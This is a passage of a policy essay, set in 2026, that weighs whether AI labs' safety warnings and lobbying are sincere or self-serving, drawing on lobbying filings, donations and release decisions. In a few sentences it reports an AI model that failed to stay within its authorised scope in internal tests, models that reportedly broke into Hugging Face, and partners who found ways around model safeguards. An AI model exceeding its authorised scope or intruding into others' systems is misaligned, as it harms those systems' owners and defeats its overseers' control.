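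Companies also don't have to state whether they support or oppose a bill. Anthropic listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns export controls, and so did Nvidia (2026). Amodei wants tighter controls on chips, which Nvidia sells, so the two companies presumably asked for opposite things, but their entries look much the same. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a bill doesn't show a company's position on it, and that the amount spent doesn't show whether the lobbying worked.

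The reports don't break down spending by topic either, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much it spent lobbying on distillation and how much on children's online safety. The federal topic lists also leave out bills in state legislatures, where much of the fight over AI safety laws has taken place. Campaign donations appear in separate records.

### The sums

The table shows what the six companies spent in the first three quarters of 2026, in millions of dollars.

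| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 | — | — |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 2.69 | — | — |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| Nvidia | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 4.69 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |

The first-quarter figures come from the filings, Munis (2026) in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and, for Microsoft, the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). For the third quarter, Infobae gives the figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gold (2026) gives Meta's in *Meta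 tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Google usually spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

Small differences in the table mean little because companies count lobbying differently. Anthropic and OpenAI use the definition in the lobbying law. Nvidia uses a tax-law definition that also includes state lobbying and campaigns aimed at the public, so its narrow lead over Anthropic in the third quarter may not be real. Google's figures also vary by source because its parent company, Alphabet, files through several subsidiaries. Issue One, a political reform group, puts Alphabet's total at $5.3 million for the second quarter.

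Another watchdog, the Project On Government Oversight, estimated that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but these affect what each company reports and can't explain why the same three figures would give a different total. The watchdog may have added the income that outside lobbying firms reported, which would count some money twice because a company's own total should already include those fees.

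All three companies spent record amounts on lobbying in the third quarter, and Anthropic spent almost six times as much as in the first quarter of 2025. Some of this growth had little to do with competitors. Axios links Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying to its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and the company later had to negotiate over the June export restrictions.

The amounts are also tiny compared with the revenue at stake. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying was about 0.012% of its revenue. If an equally good open model would take a tenth of that revenue, as assumed earlier, one month without such a model would protect about 270 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying that quarter. A company could therefore badly want protection from competition and still spend little on lobbying.

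The companies defending open models spend more on lobbying. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, which led July's letter on open weights, spent about $21 million in the first half of the year, compared with $5.75 million for Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the $21 million probably went to other issues, since Meta alone spent $13 million and Axios lists online child safety, privacy and energy among Meta's main lobbying topics. But these companies could easily afford to oppose restrictions on open models.

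Many other organisations are lobbying on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on it in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count is based on filings that contain words such as "artificial intelligence", so it includes lobbyists who raised the subject only in passing.

### Do the filings mention open-weight models?

Anthropic's two filings for the first half of 2026 both mention distillation and export controls several times, but neither names open-weight models. Nvidia's first-quarter filing doesn't name them either, though it lists competition policy and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill about foreign customers using export-controlled chips remotely.

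OpenAI's entries are much shorter. For the last quarter of 2025, its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) lists its topics in one line: "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was also lobbying on safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News. The published summaries of that quarter's filings don't mention open weights for any of the companies.

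Lobbyists may still have discussed rules on publishing model parameters. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, lists these rules among the things companies want to influence. Anthropic could have reported any such discussion under its heading "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", and OpenAI under "artificial intelligence".

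The entries on distillation and chips are more informative. They match two of the three measures that Amodei publicly asked for in July, but Anthropic was already lobbying on both in the first quarter, months before Kimi K3 appeared. So K3 didn't prompt its interest in either. The early lobbying is consistent with Amodei's account of his long-standing fears about China, but also with Anthropic having long wanted to slow its Chinese competitors.

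### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have put far more money into elections than into federal lobbying. Most of the election money goes to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Munis quotes an April 2026 estimate that major AI players had put almost $200 million into these committees.

| Group | Main donors | Money | What it wants |
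|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | Over $100 million raised by November 2025, $125 million planned | Light regulation, and federal rules in place of state ones |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | Transparency duties for leading developers, a federal framework, chip export controls |
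| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | "Tens of millions" pledged | State candidates friendly to AI |

Most of the details on Leading the Future and Meta come from *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), which also reports that Meta set up a second committee. AI Productivity, a technology site, reports Anthropic's donation and the $125 million plan. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who complains that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's donation shows that he exaggerates, but Leading the Future's budget is more than six times as large.

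Anthropic's employees have a separate fund, AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates of both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that each employee can give the fund at most $5,000 a year, so it is unlikely to rival the super PACs.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and would have banned the release of "high-risk models". The committee argued that such state laws would slow American progress and help China. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Bores himself raised $1.2 million on his first day, perhaps partly because wealthy people worried about AI safety supported him.

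These donations don't fit the capture charge well in OpenAI's case. If the leading closed developers wanted safety rules to keep out competitors, Brockman, OpenAI's president, would have little reason to fund a committee that opposes such rules. He is also on the same side as Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder accuses closed developers of wanting a cartel. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donations aren't direct evidence of company policy, but he has more to gain from OpenAI's success than almost anyone.

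Anthropic's donation is more consistent with the charge that safety arguments shield leading companies from competition, since chip export controls would slow its Chinese competitors. But transparency requirements for leading developers would apply to Anthropic itself.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked for

A company that wanted safety rules only as protection from competitors would probably seek duties for its rivals and try to avoid them itself. Each entry in the table starts with who would have been bound under the company's position. Dashes mark proposals where the comparison covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

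| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | First nobody, then itself: opposed automatic "high-risk" status for general-purpose systems, later signed a voluntary code | Itself: signed the code | Nobody: refused to sign |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Nobody: opposed it | Itself, but less strictly: asked for weaker enforcement, then cautiously favoured it | Nobody: opposed it |
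| White House consultation, March 2025 | Rivals: limits on some Chinese models, and relief from state laws for American companies | Rivals and possibly itself: tighter chip controls, and government tests of American and foreign models | — |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Itself, but less strictly: wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count | Itself: endorsed it | Nobody: lobbied against it |
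| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Itself: supported the softened final version | Itself: supported the softened final version | — |
| Illinois bills, 2026 | Nobody: backed limits on developers' liability | Itself: backed safety plans and incident reports | — |
| Massachusetts bills, July 2026 | Itself, lightly: backed the weaker bill | Itself: backed the stronger bill | — |

#### OpenAI

In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman testified to the Senate in favour of AI regulation, *TIME* published Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Documents from the European Commission showed that in 2022 OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default, which would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The European Parliament's 2023 text left the default out, but Microsoft and Google had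 lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been the cause.

Critics cite this episode as evidence that Altman was insincere. It does show that he wanted much lighter rules than his testimony suggested. But it is evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted heavy regulation to keep out smaller competitors, because the strict duties the company opposed for general-purpose systems would have been much harder for a startup to meet than for OpenAI.

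OpenAI's advice to the White House in March 2025 supports the critics better. The government had asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Exame describes OpenAI's proposal as an offer to cooperate in return for regulatory relief. OpenAI also called DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that America's closest partners ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model two months earlier. So OpenAI was openly asking for lighter rules for itself and restrictions on a company that gave away a competing product. OpenAI gave security reasons, and its proposal covered only harmful Chinese models, but officials would have had to decide which models were harmful.

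At the state level, OpenAI has mostly sought weaker requirements for AI developers. In Illinois, Munis reports, it backed a bill that would exempt developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. In Massachusetts, Axios reports, it endorsed a bill that lacked the regular independent tests and public reports of their results included in Anthropic's preferred version.

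#### Anthropic

Anthropic has more often supported rules that would bind itself, though it has also tried to soften them. In July 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047 so that California couldn't penalise a developer for poor safety practices before any harm occurred. After the bill's sponsor accepted several of its proposals, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. If Anthropic had wanted to burden its competitors, it might have kept the stricter version, since it was already writing its own safety policies. But it may have asked for the changes just to avoid being sued by California.

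*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company also lobbied members of Congress in 2025 against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The lobbying angered White House staff, who came to see the company as an obstacle. To protect state laws that would apply to it, Anthropic risked its relationship with an administration that could restrict its products. This is good evidence that its support for regulation isn't just for show.

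SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker evidence because publishing safety plans is a very small burden for a large developer. The Massachusetts bill is better evidence because regular tests and the threat of lawsuits would have been a larger burden. Anthropic could still gain if such tests kept an open-weight competitor out of the market. But none of the state measures in the table would have banned open weights as such, and OpenAI would have had to meet the same duties.

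The charge is stronger on China. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for tighter export controls on chips, which would restrict its Chinese competitors while Anthropic could keep buying them. It also recommended that the government improve its ability to test powerful models, both American and foreign, for national security risks. Testing could lead to duties for Anthropic too, so this request was less one-sided than OpenAI's.

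#### Meta

Meta published the weights of its main models through most of this period, and it objected that SB 1047 would discourage open-source AI. That position suits Meta's commercial interests as much as chip controls suit Anthropic's. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but signing added little burden, because the code mainly gives companies a simpler way to show that they meet duties the Act imposes anyway.

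Meta also opposed SB 53, although it called the law a positive step after Governor Newsom signed it. Meta has consistently tried to avoid regulation, even though it can afford it better than almost any other company. This is evidence against the assumption, often made by critics of closed developers, that big companies like regulation because they can afford it.

### What policy experts say about industry influence

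For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how.

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. No regulation or weak regulation is the opposite of what Andreessen and Sacks accuse Anthropic of wanting, and fits most of Meta's and OpenAI's positions on American bills. Regulation that put too much weight on some goals could include a rule written to prevent misuse without considering competition, which is closer to what defenders of open models fear.

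Wei and colleagues also counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

- agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials pay attention to (15 of 17)
- advocacy, which includes lobbying (13)
- influence over academic research (10)
- control over the information that officials receive (9)
- the status of AI companies, which can lead officials to defer to them (7)
- influence over the media (7)

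The counts show how many of the experts mentioned each channel, not how much influence companies gained through it. The sample is also small, at seventeen people, and predates the 2026 fights over Chinese models. Still, the experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, ahead of lobbying, and most agenda-setting never appears in a federal filing. Anthropic doesn't have to report an Amodei essay about biological weapons, for example, even if a senator reads it and then writes a bill.

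## Do developers' release decisions match their safety arguments?

A developer's release decisions are a better guide to whether it believes its own safety warnings than its testimony to Congress or lobbying disclosures, because holding back a finished product can cost it far more money.

### What each motive predicts

A developer that cares about safety should withhold a dangerous capability even if customers would pay for it, while one that cares only about competition should restrict whatever its rivals can copy and sell everything else. Both would keep the weights of their best model private and sell access to it, so we can infer almost nothing about a developer's motive from this decision, which is very common.

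A costly signal is an action that would hurt anyone who doesn't mean what they say. A policy brief that Toner co-wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds. A company can make a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. It can spend money at the start, for example on building test facilities, or commit to costs that fall due later. It can also spend money that it may partly recover, for example on research that makes models easier to interpret.

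A developer's decision is only informative about its sincerity if a purely commercial company would have been much less likely to make it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer is equally likely to be sincere or purely commercial. If both kinds would certainly keep their weights private, a decision to do so leaves the chance that the developer is sincere at 50%. If 60% of sincere developers but only 20% of commercial ones would cancel a profitable launch after a bad safety test, a cancellation raises that chance to 75%.

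Companies often have commercial reasons for caution, such as the risk of lawsuits and angry regulators. Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising. And CSET points out that a signal can hurt the company that sends it by accident. If the company didn't expect that harm, the harm is weak evidence of what it believed.

### OpenAI before it had a product

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version 8% of that size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model on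 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

OpenAI sold no language models at the time, so the delay neither protected nor reduced its sales, but it did bring publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to publish the model, describes a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming too dangerous to release.

The way OpenAI ended its restriction on GPT-2 suggests that the restriction was more than a publicity stunt. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless it saw malicious use or a partner's research changed its mind. By November, it had findings it could have used to justify withholding the model. OpenAI reported that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and that its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered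 too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI considered how much risk the full model would add, and published it. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already out (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72).

This episode is also evidence about Anthropic, because Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the February announcement. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the plan came from OpenAI's policy team, which Clark ran, while Amodei led the team that built the model. The announcement bears directly on open models, unlike Amodei's 2016 paper on AI accidents. In it, he and Clark endorsed delaying the publication of model weights two years before they had a company of their own to protect.

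### OpenAI after it had one

OpenAI made a different choice with GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the weights and sold access through an API, a service that other companies' software can call. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons:

- The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so expensive to run that only large companies could have used the weights.
- It could respond to misuse, whereas it couldn't change access to a published model that turned out to be harmful.

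The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted the decision with GPT-2, which OpenAI had once withheld for fear of misuse. If OpenAI's motive was commercial, we would expect it to keep the weights private and sell access to the model, and it listed money first among its reasons for doing so. But its third reason, that an API makes it easier to respond to misuse, was also real. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

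When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wouldn't explain how it had built the model, mainly for the competitive reasons that Sutskever gave Fortune (2023).

OpenAI published no open-weight language model for five years and nine months after GPT-2, although it did publish the weights of other systems, such as the speech recogniser Whisper. In August 2025 it released two language models called gpt-oss under a licence that allows commercial use. In the months before, DeepSeek had published its R1 model, and Sam Altman had conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source (Fortune, 2025). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* also links the release to competition from open Chinese models.

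The competition had changed, but nobody had found a way to recall a published model. According to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, the larger gpt-oss model performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and ran on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. Goldman (2025) observes in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI kept its most valuable technology to itself.

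A safety-minded developer could have made the same choice, because publishing a model adds little risk once DeepSeek has published a similar one. There is also some evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously. According to VentureBeat (2025), Altman promised the model in March and planned to release it in July. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* attributes the delays partly to extra safety tests. But the delays lasted only weeks, and before that OpenAI had published nothing comparable for years.

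### Astra's missing features

OpenAI's more recent restrictions are harder to explain as a way to protect sales. On 1 September 2026, it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest on its scale. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking features, and the version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI set no end date for the restrictions but said it planned to widen access.

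Astra's refusals don't protect its weights, since competitors can't download them anyway. The refusals make Astra's hacking skills harder to distil, but they also drive away security firms that would pay for those skills. OpenAI may also have been worried about the US government, which had forced Anthropic's newest models offline in June. Aspen Digital notes that OpenAI reportedly agreed with the administration that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6 until officials had tested it.

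The release looks less cautious compared with OpenAI's 2024 promise. In its comment to the government, OpenAI said it would not deploy a model with a High or Critical risk, or train one with a Critical risk, unless safeguards could reduce the risk to Medium. That exception could cover Astra if its refusals work well enough. But the promise seems to limit what OpenAI would build, while by 2026 the company was mostly limiting who could use what it had built.

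Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence of caution in OpenAI's record, because the company gave up sales of a new flagship while its competitors kept selling theirs. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, even a company with no interest in safety might have hesitated to sell one that could do the same from customers' accounts.

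### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. That explains why the newest Claude is closed, but not why the first one, from 2023, still is. Anyone can now download much more capable models from Z.ai or DeepSeek, so publishing the first Claude would add almost no risk, and the time-window argument no longer applies to it. Anthropic may be protecting trade secrets, or may see no benefit in the work of releasing it.

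Anthropic gave up more commercially with its first major release decision. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei says the company had a working Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but held it back, and so lost the lead in consumer AI. The CSET brief treats this as a costly signal, because Anthropic avoided setting off a race by waiting until another company had released a similar product. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she and her co-authors published this praise of Anthropic.

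The delay did cost Anthropic a great deal, but in 2022 few people expected a chatbot to attract hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less than it did, so the decision is weaker evidence of its priorities than the eventual loss suggests.

Anthropic also made a written promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic then dropped that commitment. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios, the new version says Anthropic will delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that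 stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on.

Kaplan's argument is coherent. If OpenAI is about to release an equally dangerous model, a delay by Anthropic gives defenders very little extra time, whereas a delay by a company six months ahead could give them six months. But a company with a big lead also loses less business to competitors by delaying. The new promise therefore applies only when keeping it would hurt Anthropic least, so it is much weaker evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the old one was. Critics also learned that Anthropic would abandon a safety promise under competitive pressure, which makes its other promises less credible.

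### Mythos and Fable

Six weeks after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic held back a model. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, but offered the model only through Project Glasswing because of its hacking ability. Tech Trenches reports that around 40 companies were in the programme, and that an unauthorised group gained access through a contractor's account on the day of the announcement. Stability AI had a similar problem in 2022, when it tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

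Anthropic sacrificed revenue by withholding Mythos, because it makes most of its money from recent models. If it had cared only about competition, it would have kept the weights private and sold access to everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

Commercial motives could also explain why Anthropic held back Mythos. In an April podcast, Altman mocked the warnings about the model as a strange kind of marketing, comparing them to announcing a bomb and then threatening to drop it on people. Anthropic also needed more computing power. It was renting an entire data centre from SpaceX by June, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by holding back a large model. Holding a model back also prevents competitors from distilling it. Each of these benefits seems less valuable to Anthropic than two months of sales, but together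 they make the sacrifice smaller than it looks.

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in early June. Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, plus more guardrails and safety filters (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous.

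A company worried about misuse can say that it restricted the hacking ability and sold the rest. That argument depends on the guardrails working, because defenders were far from ready. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to confirm 1,587 serious flaws in open-source software. It had reported an estimated 530 of them to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

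If Anthropic had followed the time-window argument strictly, it would have waited for many more of these repairs. Instead, it started selling Fable as soon as it trusted the safeguards. That may have been reasonable, but Anthropic judged the safeguards itself while every week of delay was costing it money.

### Meta and Google

Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. But Meta also had a commercial reason to change its policy just as its safety concerns grew. TechRepublic calls the Llama models "underwhelming", and a company loses little by giving away a model that few people would pay for, while a better model is worth more as a closed product.

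Four months after Muse Spark, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. Shortly before that, Zuckerberg had argued that wide access to "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future run by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. If he believed this without reservation, Meta would have published Muse Spark's weights as well, but advocates of openness also make exceptions when they have something valuable to sell.

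Google sells access to its Gemini models, which it has kept closed since the first version in 2023, and publishes the weights of a weaker family called Gemma. This division fits either a safety motive or a commercial one, because a model that is too weak to be dangerous is usually also too weak to take customers from Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July that an industry-funded body under federal oversight should test models before release. His proposal would apply to Google's own products, but it doesn't explain where Google draws the line between Gemma and Gemini. Google's decision on whether to publish an old Gemini model after open competitors have overtaken it would reveal more about its motive.

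### Washington takes Fable offline

The strongest argument against the charge of self-interest is that Anthropic's warnings seem to have hurt its own business. On 12 June, days after Fable went on sale, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreigners could no longer use either model, even inside the United States, and Bove notes that this would have included Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again before it lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

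Transformer reconstructs how this happened, largely from press reports. Officials had tested Fable before its release and hadn't told Anthropic to hold it back. Then Amazon's researchers got Fable to reveal flaws in software code. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with the administration, and the government soon gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic replied that the finding wasn't serious, and an independent security expert agreed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly answered "That's the point" when Amodei told him that the export restrictions would force the model off the market.

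Critics blamed the ban on Anthropic's own rhetoric. Digital Today reports that shortly before the ban, Amodei published an essay warning that AI could endanger the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, and that regulators were moving too slowly. Yann LeCun accused him of "ridiculous fearmongering" and said he had brought the ban on himself.

The rhetoric may have made officials more nervous, but the ban had several other possible causes. The White House was already annoyed that Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials believed had ties to China. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* cites a Semafor report that possible Chinese access to Mythos contributed to the decision, though Anthropic says officials never raised this in discussions of the restrictions. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute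 with the Pentagon. A week into the ban, Transformer wrote that nobody outside knew whether security or dislike of Anthropic had motivated it.

The suspension threatened Anthropic's business. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) says that the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their best models around the world. Bove adds that, just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, investors would have to consider the risk of the government switching off its products. The French company Mistral reportedly saw an opportunity for its open-weight models, which no American official could switch off for its customers. If Anthropic was using fear to weaken open competitors, it badly misjudged the result.

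But the loss doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings were sincere, because an insincere strategy can also fail. Anthropic presumably didn't expect its warnings to lead to an export ban, so the loss is the accidental kind of cost that CSET describes. Its later actions are more informative. It promised to give the government early access to future models, and in July Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests. If Anthropic cared only about sales, it might have campaigned for less government power over releases after a government decision took away its two best products. But it also needed good relations with the administration before its share sale, and predictable tests would be better for business than another 90-minute ultimatum.

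Anthropic's resistance to the ban is harder to interpret. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had refused requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Sacks accused the company of downplaying a way around its safeguards that a trusted partner had found. A very cautious developer might have withdrawn the model before arguing its case.

However, people who don't sell Claude also thought the restriction was a mistake. Security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's security chief, argued that it harmed defenders more than attackers. Toner said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that export controls were the wrong tool, because they kept the models from allied governments when those governments were supposed to be using them for defence. After the ban, Anthropic published tests of the same technique on less capable models already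 on sale. If the weaker models revealed the same flaws, withdrawing Fable protected very little, and Aspen Digital takes the tests as an indirect criticism of the ban's usefulness.

### Counting Anthropic's warnings

During the suspension, the *Financial Times* published an analysis of how often the two leading closed developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had talked about danger in 2026. It covered official statements, social media posts and articles, including those by Amodei and Altman. According to Digital Today's summary, Anthropic used words related to risk, regulation and safety about 5 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 times for OpenAI.

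| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 |

The count shows that Anthropic emphasised danger about eight times as much as OpenAI did. It doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated, because the justified number of warnings depends on how dangerous the models are. Some of the difference also comes from the subject matter. Anthropic spent the spring finding security flaws with Mythos, so it would often write "vulnerability", even when announcing that one had been fixed.

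How much developers talk about safety also doesn't predict their release decisions very well. OpenAI used little safety language, yet by the end of September it had restricted Astra's hacking features and shelved its successor. Anthropic put Fable on general sale while most of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, even though the company had talked about safety much more.

A series of counts of Anthropic's warnings over a longer period would test motive better than a single total for half a year, which can't show what the warnings depend on. It would support the critics if warnings became more frequent whenever a cheap open-weight model appeared and less frequent when Anthropic had a new product to launch, and it would support Anthropic if they followed the results of safety tests instead.

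## Who argues for caution without selling AI models?

Anthropic's sincerity about its warnings matters less if people who gain nothing from closed models reach the same conclusions. Several have, though most ask for tests or a gradual release and few for a ban. Others with equally little to gain think the evidence doesn't yet justify restrictions.

### Four checks for independence

Four checks give a rough idea of whether someone has a commercial stake in the answer:

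- **Salary:** does a company that sells AI pay this person?
- **Equity:** does the person own part of such a company?
- **Funder:** who pays for the person's employer or research, and would that donor profit from the advice?
- **Career ties:** did the person use to work for an AI company, or might they want to?

The checks should also cover companies that profit from open models, such as chipmakers and hosting firms. Equity is the hardest to check because researchers rarely publish a list of their investments. Few experts pass all four checks, since AI companies have employed or funded so many of the people who understand the technology. It is therefore more useful to ask how large each expert's stake is, and which answer it favours, than to label experts as independent or compromised.

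### Who favours caution, and what do they want?

The British government runs AISI, so no AI company pays its staff's salaries. But AISI has reasons to stay on good terms with closed developers. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, works with the voice company ElevenLabs, and raises money from outside partners for a £27 million research programme. It also needs closed developers' cooperation to test their models, and its researchers could probably find jobs with them. Even so, its main finding on open models did not help those developers, because it showed that much cheaper competitors were only a few months behind.

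AISI doesn't ask for a ban on open-weight models. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls them "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". AISI considers it especially important that developers remove dangerous material from the training data, and that auditors get full access to a model so that they can try retraining it for harmful purposes, as an attacker would. In joint research with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, AISI found that filtering the data protected against such retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training. AISI also lists as options staged release and keeping the weights of high-risk systems private. A body that wanted to protect closed developers would have little reason to work on making open releases safer.

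Yoshua Bengio holds posts at the Université de Montréal, the research institute Mila and LawZero, a non-profit he founded (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). None of them competes with Claude or ChatGPT. He supported Amodei's warning to the Senate in 2023 and now chairs an international review of the evidence, whose latest edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commented on drafts, but so did Meta and Hugging Face, and the writers include prominent sceptics of restrictions.

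The report officially makes no specific policy recommendations, and a disclaimer says it doesn't necessarily represent Bengio's views. Even so, it says developers shouldn't publish weights without first evaluating the risks, including what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards. It also accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the extra risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous.

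Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the report, holds a university post but also has ties to the AI industry. He worked for Google for a decade until 2023 and was an early investor in Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. He has opposed publishing the weights of the largest models, a position closer to a ban than that of Bengio's report. Helen Toner also has a career tie to the industry, having served on OpenAI's board, but she recommends only short delays and better forecasting.

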